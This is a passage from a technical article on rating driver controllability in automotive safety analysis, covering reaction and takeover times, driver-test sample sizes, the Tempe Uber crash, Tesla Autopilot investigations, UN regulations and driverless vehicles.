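Part of that range reflects different kinds of braking. The slower times come from ordinary traffic, where drivers think before they brake and are often in no hurry. The faster times come from learned responses. According to Ellims and Monkhouse, the brain evaluates the cue in these cases within 100 to 250 milliseconds and the body responds at 300 to 500 milliseconds. A driver in an emergency is therefore not equally likely to take half a second or four seconds.

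Many drivers in emergencies also brake too gently or not at all. Accident records make this look somewhat more common than it is, because they leave out the drivers who braked in time to avoid an accident. But an analyst still can't assume that drivers will use the car's full braking power.

In the earlier example of a runaway car, the time limits of 0.7 to 2.3 seconds all fall within the published range of braking reaction times. For a fault like that, the team cannot use a reaction time from the literature to tell C1 from C3, so it needs either to test that situation or to assign a cautious rating.

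### How many drivers a test needs

Suppose each driver has the same probability *p* of avoiding the harm and the drivers' results are independent. The probability that all *n* drivers succeed is then *pⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above *p*, the test must be one that a fault with a success rate of only *p* would pass at most 5% of the time:

*pⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

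This gives 19 drivers for a success rate of 85%, 29 for 90% and 299 for 99%. The number is roughly three divided by the failure rate the team wants to rule out. If the team plans from the start to allow one failure, it needs 30 drivers for 85%, 46 for 90% and 473 for 99%.

The usual test uses 20 drivers. In the RESPONSE procedure, as Galaske and colleagues describe it, a system passes for C2 if all of them succeed. An informative annex to ISO 26262-3 accepts the same test as suitable evidence for C2. Twenty successes out of 20 show with 95% confidence that at least 86% of drivers would succeed, a figure practitioners usually round down to 85%.

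But C2 requires at least 90% of drivers to be able to control the fault, and a test with 20 drivers gives only 88% confidence that the success rate exceeds 90%. The table shows the chance that a fault passes tests of different sizes, depending on the share of all drivers who could control it.

| True success rate | Passes 20 of 20 | Passes 29 of 29 | Passes 299 of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | almost never |
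| 90% | 12% | 5% | almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A fault on the border between C2 and C3 therefore has about a one in eight chance of passing the customary test. Adding nine drivers would reduce this to one in twenty. The larger test also rejects more faults that deserve C2. A fault that 95% of drivers can control belongs well inside C2, but it fails the 20-driver test nearly two times out of three and the 29-driver test more than three times out of four.

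The gap between 85% and 90% makes a fairly small difference to risk. If 15% of drivers fail instead of 10%, the fault causes harm 1.5 times as often, whereas a whole controllability class represents a roughly tenfold difference. A team could justify the smaller test with other evidence, such as reaction data or an expert review, but it shouldn't claim that the test alone has shown 90%.

Repeating the test or discarding runs after seeing the results does more damage. If a team runs the 20-driver test five times on an unchanged design that 90% of drivers can control, the design has a 48% chance of passing at least once. A team might also discard a run as invalid because the driver was looking at the radio when the fault occurred, even though people do that on real roads too. The team has to set the rules for excluding runs before testing the first driver.

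If 89 unprepared drivers had each experienced one motor fault and all had stayed in their lane, the result would have shown a success rate of at least 96.7%, which is well within C2 but short of C1. The 89 runs in the Brabus cannot support that figure because runs by the same driver are not independent.

Most test programmes cannot demonstrate a C1 rating. A team would need to test 299 drivers without a failure, and even if 99.9% of the population could control the fault, about one such test in four would fail. Galaske and colleagues consider studies with naive drivers realistic only up to the 90% level. C3 needs no driver test, because it assumes the least about people and leads to the strictest engineering. The classes that relax the engineering most therefore have the least supporting evidence. For the runaway car in town, changing the rating from C2 to C1 lowers the ASIL from C to B,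 and that change will almost always depend on someone's judgement.

### How consistently engineers judge controllability

Galaske and colleagues tested whether experts judge more consistently than other people. They recruited 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. Everyone drove the same static simulator and went through four critical situations twice each. In some, an assistance system suddenly steered to the right, and in others, an automated system prompted the driver to take over because of an obstacle ahead. Each time, the participants rated how disturbing the situation had been, using Neukum and colleagues' scale.

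The spread of ratings differed significantly between experts and non-experts in only one of the eight situations, so there is little evidence that expertise made the ratings more consistent. The experts gave higher ratings on average in all eight, significantly so in three, which suggests that they are somewhat more cautious. With repetition, both groups got used to a fault to about the same degree.

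The study had no correct answer to compare the ratings with, and the participants rated disturbance instead of choosing a controllability class. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference in spread. Still, the results give reason to doubt that replacing 20 ordinary drivers with a few specialists would produce a more precise rating.

*SAFARI*, the September 2026 benchmark that compares language models with a simple rule, contains 3,000 cases from real industrial hazard analyses. Certified safety engineers rated the cases in workshops, and two engineers then reviewed each one independently. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

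That figure covers all the annotations together, including descriptions of the hazard and the people at risk, so agreement on controllability alone could be higher or lower. The reviewers may also have agreed more often because they had trained beforehand on the same definitions and difficult examples, and because they were checking existing analyses. Accepting a colleague's C2 is easier than arriving at C2 independently. Every case concerns the same malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, so the figure may not apply to steering or brake faults.

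Nine language models rated 1,000 of the benchmark's cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on controllability, with a macro-F1 of 0.216, compared with 0.145 for the simple rule. For each class, precision is the proportion of cases the model put in the class that belong there, and recall is the proportion of cases belonging in the class that the model put there. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

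A perfect score is 1, but a model can score low even if most of its answers are right. If 90% of cases belong to one of four classes and a model always chooses that class, it is right 90% of the time. But its F1 is 0.95 for that class and zero for the other three, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.24. The best models in *SAFARI* scored below that on controllability, so they were poor at telling the classes apart. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the controllability ratings worse, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.058.

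In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h towards a junction, and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead when the motor starts to drive the car forward. The experts rated the case C1, which led to ASIL B, while the model rated it C3, which led to ASIL D. The benchmark paper suggests that the model's rating was based on how bad the collision would be and did not account for the distance available.

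The experts' answer is plausible, but it depends on how hard the car accelerates, which the case does not specify. If the fault holds the car at 40 km/h, a driver who can brake at 6 metres per second squared has about 2 seconds to start braking. If the fault makes the car accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the driver has only 1.2 seconds. The benchmark's input fields include speed, distance, weather and visibility, but not acceleration. The workshop engineers may have known the acceleration from their projects, so some of the disagreement between models and experts could come from missing information. Two engineers who assumed different accelerations could also disagree.

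### Who and what the tests leave out

The sample-size calculation assumes that the test drivers are a random sample of everyone who will drive the car, but they seldom are. The inexperienced group in the BMW study came from the area around the company's development centre. Their average age was 33, and only 10% were women. This matters little when comparing experts with other people, but 20 drivers from such a group would not show that 86% of all motorists could control a fault.

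Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) wrote *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* as a successor to the RESPONSE code for more highly automated cars. They ask developers to consider age, gender, cultural background and previous experience when choosing participants. They also ask whether a failure would remain controllable for an elderly driver, or for someone with an acute medical condition or motion sickness. Including a few older people in a group of 20 is not enough to answer the question for elderly drivers. If three take part and all succeed, the result shows with 95% confidence only that more than 37% of older drivers would succeed.

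Tests also leave out fatigue and impairment because ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is fit to drive. The percentages therefore describe only fit drivers. Suppose 99.5% of fit drivers can control a fault, but one driver in twenty is drunk or exhausted and only half of those succeed. The success rate over all drivers is then 97%, and a fault that seemed to be C1 is C2 in practice. There are good ethical reasons not to expose exhausted people to a real hazard, but simulators make some of this testing possible.

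Test participants also know that they are in a test. Even without knowing which fault will come, they probably watch the road more closely than they would on the way home from work. This alertness can do little to speed up a reflexive steering correction, which starts within about 0.2 seconds anyway. It helps far more when the response requires thought, because a driver who expects trouble needs less time to notice and understand the fault.

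Real surprise can also stop people from acting at all. Ellims and Monkhouse cite research on disasters in which 10% to 20% of people stayed calm, about 75% were stunned and bewildered, and the rest behaved inappropriately. These proportions may not carry over to car faults, but they suggest that a calm volunteer on a test track is a poor guide to how drivers would react to a fault that needs an unusual response. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that if a fault demands complex actions from the driver, designers must keep it mild and slow enough that the driver isn't under much stress.

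Driver tests can also underestimate controllability, because they usually leave out other people on the road. Ellims and Monkhouse note that engineers generally know little about how much control these people have. In a test on an empty track, a car that drifts across the line counts as a failure, even if an oncoming driver would have made room for it.

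## What changes when the driver only supervises

A driver who is steering feels a sideways pull through the wheel and already has both hands in place to correct it. When the car steers and the driver only supervises, the driver may not feel the pull or have their hands on the wheel. They have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take the controls before harm becomes unavoidable. Almost all of this can take longer than it would for a driver who is steering, while the time available stays the same.

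The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car controls either its speed or its steering. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 do not rely on anyone taking over. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the important one for controllability, because a Level 2 driver has to notice trouble unaided, while a Level 3 driver is supposed to get a warning.

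### Where shared control fails

The MISRA guidelines treated driving as one loop with a person in it. Monkhouse and colleagues split that loop into three layers, taken from a 1985 model by the psychologist John Michon. The strategy layer covers decisions such as which route to take. The manoeuvring layer covers tasks that last a few seconds, such as negotiating a junction, and the control layer covers split-second steering and braking. In each layer, the person, the automation or both can do the work.

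The enhanced model also includes what the driver and the automation each perceive. Both build up a picture of the road from their senses or sensors, and both should correct it when new information doesn't fit. The two pictures can differ if, for example, packed snow blocks the radar. The automation may then no longer detect the car ahead, while the driver still sees it and assumes that the system does too. The driver may learn of the difference only when their own car fails to slow down.

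Monkhouse and colleagues applied the model to three features. For each driving task, they asked who does it, who monitors it and who could keep it safe if something went wrong. Adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, is weakest when another car cuts in. A person can see from the car's movement that it is about to change lanes. The system reacts only once the car is well into the lane, when it may need to brake harder than it is allowed to. The driver is still steering, so they will usually have noticed and braked already.

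Adding lane centring makes this a Level 2 system and takes away the steering that kept the driver involved. Monkhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers look less far ahead when the car steers than when it only controls the speed. The driver must also judge whether the conditions suit the automation, a task that manual driving never included. Drivers mostly learn to do this from how the system behaved on earlier trips, not from the handbook, so a long run of good behaviour can lead them to trust it in conditions it cannot handle.

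The third feature, traffic jam assist, affects 8 of the 26 groups of driving tasks in the analysis. For most of these, the vehicle both does the task and monitors it, but the driver still shares responsibility for safety. The driver is therefore expected to take over a task they have stopped monitoring. Monkhouse and colleagues call the feature Level 3 but expect its driver to stay vigilant, which is stricter than the usual definition. They add that systems with similar names can have different abilities. Audi's marketing showed the system in its Q7 following traffic around a stranded vehicle, which the version in the Q2 could not do, so someone who drives both cars has to remember when each one requires them to step in.

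The model shows where a handover between person and machine can fail. It doesn't include time, but Monkhouse and colleagues plan to add it.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, though the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were quicker if the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

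Drivers may take longer than this on real roads, where they are less prepared than test participants. An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who determine the controllability class. Suppose takeover times in some situation follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. One driver in ten would then need more than about 4.5 seconds, and one in a hundred more than about 7.5 seconds. A fault that left 3 seconds would give the average driver enough time but would still be rated C3.

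Takeover times vary even more without time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. These times show how long drivers may take if a warning doesn't seem urgent, but not what the same people could do in an emergency, because some of the slow ones were probably unhurried.

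After first touching the controls, drivers also need time to steer steadily again. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off before their steering became stable. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. Drivers can avoid many hazards long before their steering has settled, since braking in a straight line requires little fine control. Changing lanes in dense traffic is harder because the driver must know what is beside and behind the car. Monkhouse and colleagues cite further evidence that drivers who have been out of the loop respond later and may then steer too strongly or erratically.

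A fast reaction can be a bad sign. Gold and colleagues compared warnings 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle in *"Take over!"* (2013). Drivers with less time acted sooner, but they made poorer decisions and checked their surroundings less. Takeover times alone would make the shorter warning look better, so a controllability test also has to record any new harm, such as a swerve into another car.

### The Tempe crash

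On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its experimental driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

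| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 70 km/h | Looks down to where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Car leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
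| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked her for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it kept treating her as a new object.

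Uber suppressed braking for one second to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and relied on the operator to act if the danger was real. But the system did not alert her when that second began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to avoid the crash, because even a practised driver's fastest steering reflex takes about that long to begin. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have been better. A car braking at the rate police measured there (0.92 g) needs about 21 metres to stop from the Volvo's speed, and the Volvo covered that distance in little more than a second.

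The operator's only real chance of avoiding the crash was to see the pedestrian herself. NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The lower figure assumes that the driver could not have seen her until the car came out of the bend. NTSB calculates that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. That figure is somewhat cautious because it accounts for the time needed to stop but not for the shorter distance the car covers while braking. Based on distance, the driver had about 2.7 seconds to start braking, and the operator looked up just as that time ended.

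Whether the crash was controllable therefore depends on whether the operator is assumed to follow Uber's procedures. For an operator who did, with eyes on the road and a foot over the brake, it probably was. The actual operator had a television programme streaming on her phone for the whole trip and spent about a third of her time looking down while the car was moving. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took over within 3 seconds. She could respond to an alert, but she was not monitoring the road closely enough to manage without one.

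The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but also faulted Uber for failing to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. This tendency is closely related to the automation bias that researchers find in medicine and software. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's cameras could have revealed her habit, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

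Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, because of possible radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with these systems on. The systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake at 1.4 seconds. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but it suggests that the car was better protected before Uber modified it.

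The pedestrian was also one of the persons involved. She had a clear view of the headlights, but video shows her looking towards the car only about a second before impact. The NTSB thinks drugs may have impaired her perception or judgement. An analyst would have been wrong to count on either her or the operator to react in time.

### What the Autopilot investigation found

The Tempe operator was a trained employee in an experimental car, but Tesla sold Autopilot, a Level 2 system, to ordinary drivers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

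For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The figure for steering was 78%. Most of the drivers had enough time to react but did not use it.

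The findings are strong evidence of how supervision fails but weak evidence of how often it fails, so they do not establish a controllability class. They include only crashes, which leaves out every driver who saw the hazard and braked. If 1,000 drivers met a stationary fire engine and 995 avoided it, the crash records would contain only the other five. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla learned of crashes mostly when an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

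Autopilot monitored drivers mainly by detecting their hands on the wheel. Fortune (2022) reported from an earlier stage of the investigation that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, yet did nothing to avoid the crash. In the crashes with video, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average, which is far too late for almost any takeover.

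Drivers also crash when they don't know which mode is active. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car could continue at speed with nobody steering. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which drivers appeared to have switched off the automatic steering inadvertently. Of the 55 it studied closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then took over again. In the Teslas, a small correction could end the steering assistance, which may have discouraged drivers from steering at all.

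According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), the agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall that December to add controls and warnings through a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, almost 99%, as having received the update by the end of 2025. This figure does not measure whether the update worked.

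In April 2024, NHTSA had already closed its original Autopilot investigation and opened a new one into whether Tesla's recall had fixed the problem. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found that the update did not change when the warnings began. Carrier Management (2024) adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

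NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the remedy by early December 2026, and fatal crashes continue. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri motorway at 117 km/h in April 2025. Tesla's report to the regulator lists driver assistance as engaged, but the account of what happened is redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) adds three fatal crashes with driver assistance engaged, taken from the regulator's records. The system may have been engaged without causing the crashes, and because the details are redacted, outsiders cannot tell how long the drivers had to react.

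In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which a driver must still supervise. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the investigation covers 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries in total. A driver supervising the car must notice that it isn't slowing for a red light, and by the time this is obvious there may be little room left to stop.

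The driver's own intervention can also cause harm. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The ability to override a system makes an event controllable only if the driver is likely to use that ability correctly.

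### Rating controllability when nothing has failed

Uber's driving system recorded no sensor or system failure on the night of the Tempe crash. It worked as designed, but the design did not adequately handle a person crossing in the middle of the block. A case like this therefore falls under the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, uses the severity and controllability scales from ISO 26262 to decide whether a hazardous event needs further work, but doesn't turn them into an ASIL. If the event could injure someone (S above 0) and people could not generally control it (C above 0), the developers must set a criterion for acceptable risk and show that the system meets it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition with "and" in one place and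 "or" in another. Only "and" makes sense, because an event that can't injure anyone needs no further work even if nobody can control it.

SOTIF sets a low threshold for requiring an acceptance criterion. An event rated S1 and C1 needs one, even though it is QM under ISO 26262 at every level of exposure. The criterion might be that the automated function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Developers then break the criterion down into targets they can test in simulation, on a track or on the road.

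Under SOTIF, the analyst's rating should also account for the people involved reacting late or not at all, if the system makes that likely. It should also account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as reading messages while a Level 2 system steers, so a manufacturer that knows some drivers will look away can't base its rating only on attentive drivers. NHTSA counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role when it closed its Autopilot investigation.

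Inattention can lower the success rate, as alcohol and exhaustion do. Suppose 99.5% of attentive drivers would avoid a stationary vehicle that the automation has missed, but a quarter of drivers have stopped paying attention and only half of those look up in time. The overall success rate is then 87%, so an event that seemed to be C1 is C3.

Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of how easily an analyst can miss this. A hands-off feature should work only on suitable roads but switches on elsewhere because the perception software misjudges the road. They rate the event QM in their functional safety analysis, reasoning that the driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis, they rate it S2 and C2 and find that it needs further safety measures.

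The conclusion about SOTIF is sound, but the reason for the QM rating is not, because a driver who is responsible for the car may still be unable to react in time. In the ASIL table, an event rated S2 and C2 is QM only if exposure is E2 or lower, so the rating needs evidence that the situation is rare. If the situation took up more than 10% of driving time, the same event would be ASIL B.

### How UN regulations turn reaction time into rules

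ISO standards are voluntary, but many countries outside the United States only allow the sale of cars that meet United Nations regulations. Two of these regulations set rules for drivers who have handed some or all of the driving to the car.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the car approaches a planned handover point, such as the end of the motorway, the system must ask the driver to take over while the car still has time to stop by itself if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The request must become more insistent within four seconds.

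If the driver does not respond to the takeover request, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. Until then, the system has to keep driving and deal with any emergency. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Most drivers in the takeover experiments reached the controls in less than ten seconds, but Merat and colleagues found that stable steering took 35 to 40 seconds.

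The system must also check that the driver is available to take over by detecting at least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. These checks can detect a sleeping driver, but they don't require the driver to watch the road, because at Level 3 the system is responsible for noticing the hazard. The driver's reaction can help, but the safeguard is the car's ability to stop if the driver doesn't react.

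Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which require the driver to stay attentive. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away from the road, the car must ask them to look back after about five seconds at most. The warnings then escalate, and if the driver still does not respond, the car should bring itself to a stop. A driver who repeatedly ignores the warnings loses access to the feature for the rest of the trip.

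The regulation also requires the system to let the driver override it at any time and to keep its manoeuvres mild and predictable enough for a person to correct. Protean's engineers took the same approach when they limited the power difference between the in-wheel motors. This approach works better for sudden steering than for a failure to brake, because a limit on steering force does not help a driver whose car is heading steadily towards a stationary lorry.

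### Whether monitoring restores controllability

Supporters of driver monitoring argue that supervised driving goes wrong mainly because drivers are inattentive, so a system that keeps them attentive should restore most of the controllability that automation takes away. The Autopilot data support the first claim, since attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

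Driver monitoring is unlikely to prevent a crash through a last-moment warning, but it could help by correcting a habit of looking away. The Tempe operator's final glance away began six seconds before impact and lasted five. A camera with a five-second limit would have warned her about one second before impact, when she looked up anyway. On the same stretch of road 23 minutes earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. A warning then, or a supervisor's call after one of her previous shifts, could have ended the habit before the crash.

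Critics object that a camera measures where people look, not whether they are ready to act. The best evidence for this is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, in which drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in their path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

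Those drivers had noticed the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Monitoring had helped them notice it sooner, but not realise sooner that they had to act. The 72% success rate is far below the 90% that C2 requires. The rate could be higher on the road, because drivers on a test track may trust the organisers not to let them crash, and some may have regarded a bag as harmless.

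Crashes with Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera, show that monitoring does not prevent all inattention. The NTSB investigated one in Philadelphia in which the driver failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. It attributed this to a possible combination of impairment, speeding and disengagement from driving, probably from phone use and overreliance on the automation. The car was travelling at 116 km/h in a 72 km/h zone, which also left its collision avoidance systems less time to help.

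The two views are compatible if monitoring is treated as a way to reduce inattention, not as proof that an event is controllable. A manufacturer that wants a C2 rating for a supervised system would still need to show that at least 90% of drivers intervene when the car makes a mistake. The drivers would first need enough trouble-free driving to start trusting the system, so the test would take much longer than a fault injection test with a driver who is already steering.

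## Vehicles with no driver to react

A driverless car has nobody on board whose job is to correct a fault, so the cautious approach is to rate every hazardous event C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that this will generally be the rating from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind, disabled or unable to drive. This is too cautious for Level 3, which still needs a driver who can take over on request, but it suits a car that carries only passengers.

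### What changes if every event is C3

With controllability fixed at C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure. An event previously rated C1 can move up two levels, from ASIL B to D at S3 and E4, or from QM to B at S2 and E3. An event previously rated C0 can change even more, from no ASIL to ASIL D at S3 and E4.

The increase also affects parts unrelated to automation. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (Shah and Ibarra, 2025) describes the problem from the point of view of the companies that make them. A part may do the same work and fail in the same ways whether or not the car drives itself, yet the driverless car needs it at a higher ASIL. The part then costs more to develop, and the company cannot easily reuse one it already makes. A team can avoid this by classifying the risk another way, but its analysis then no longer conforms to the standard.

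Shah and Ibarra propose updating the definition of controllability to cover situations in which no human can intervene. They consider this difficult because the same definition has to work for cars with and without drivers, and it has to keep the principles behind the original so that the change does not accidentally introduce new risks.

Their complaint is only partly justified, because a part that fails exactly as it did before can still be more dangerous without a driver to compensate. A C1 rating assumes that at most about 1% of people fail to avoid the harm. If nothing replaces the driver and nobody else can help, the same fault causes harm at least 100 times as often, or at least 10 times as often for a part rated C2.

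However, C3 is too strict for some faults. When a car's brake lights fail, the drivers behind are best placed to avoid a crash, whether or not the car in front drives itself. Other faults are dangerous mainly because there is a driver. A seat that suddenly slides backwards can pull a driver's feet off the pedals, but in a driverless car it will probably do little more than startle a passenger. The severity of that event falls, so its controllability hardly matters. A team that changes only the controllability column will therefore get some ratings wrong. It needs to reassess what would happen in each hazardous event and who could still react.

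### Duties that nobody wrote down

Keeping the old ratings can be more dangerous than raising them too far. In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) consider a company that adds an automation kit to an ordinary vehicle. The maker's argument that the vehicle's brakes, lights and engine are safe enough relied partly on a competent driver. If the maker gave a part a lower ASIL because a driver would cope with its failure, the automation now has to cope instead.

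When brake assistance fails, the pedal becomes much stiffer and a driver presses harder. If a self-driving kit works the pedal with an actuator that is only strong enough for assisted brakes, the car will slow down too gently. Anti-lock brakes can stop working after too much use on a slippery road, and the driver is then supposed to pump the pedal. If the headlights fail at speed on a dark road, a driver may have to steer by starlight until the car has stopped.

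The company that makes the kit may not know about these duties because it may never have seen the analysis behind the vehicle's ratings. There can also be many places to look for them. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, describes the human driver as the usual fallback for failures that the engineers did not anticipate. The software in one 2013 Scania vehicle had about 1,400 functional elements and 15,000 communication links between them, before anyone added automation.

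The best remedy is to obtain or reconstruct the original assumptions, then check that the automation can do everything they require of a driver. If the assumptions are not available, Koopman, Kane and Black recommend analysing how each component can fail and how the automation would respond. They also recommend assuming that any defect reported in a comparable production car can happen in the automated one. Such defects include brakes that respond late and a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's actual direction.

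The defect reports are useful because they can include faults the engineers did not think of. But they probably leave out many of the faults that matter here, since a driver who easily corrects a small fault has little reason to report it.

### A proposal to rate the fallback and the car's predictability

Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work at Daimler Truck's subsidiary Torc Robotics, propose replacing the driver's contribution with two new ratings. Transferability measures whether the vehicle can switch from its main driving system to a dedicated fallback in time. Predictability measures whether other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to act.

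A successful transfer ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip safely. The vehicle must reach this state without creating new hazards for passengers or anyone outside. The definition also requires it to stop within the fault-tolerant time interval (FTTI), which is often impossible if taken literally. A car travelling at 110 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 5 seconds to stop, but the FTTI for a serious steering fault may be only a fraction of a second. The proposal's class criteria are more practical because they compare the FTTI with the time at which the fallback starts to act.

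| Class number | Transferability (T) | Predictability (P) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seamless, fully redundant fallback | All measures stay within their limits |
| 1 | Reliable fallback with reduced function | Occasional departures that have an explanation |
| 2 | Partial or uncertain fallback, perhaps only a stop in the lane | One or more measures fail in particular conditions or for particular road users |
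| 3 | No fallback that is defined or achievable | A measure fails systematically, or several fail together |

Shinde and colleagues distinguish between the fallback that developers claim for a vehicle and the one it can achieve in a given place. Suppose the developers claim T1 because the vehicle can pull over to the hard shoulder. If roadworks block the shoulder, the vehicle can only stop in its lane, which is T2. When the gap is one class, as here, the developers must qualify their claim, test further or keep the vehicle away from such roads. If the gap is two classes or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions.

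One of the four measures of predictability compares the vehicle's motion with what people would expect in that setting, based for example on records of human driving. Another checks whether its indicators and brake lights match its movements. A third counts abrupt movements that have no good explanation, such as sudden braking in free-flowing traffic, but excludes justified ones such as braking for a hidden pedestrian.

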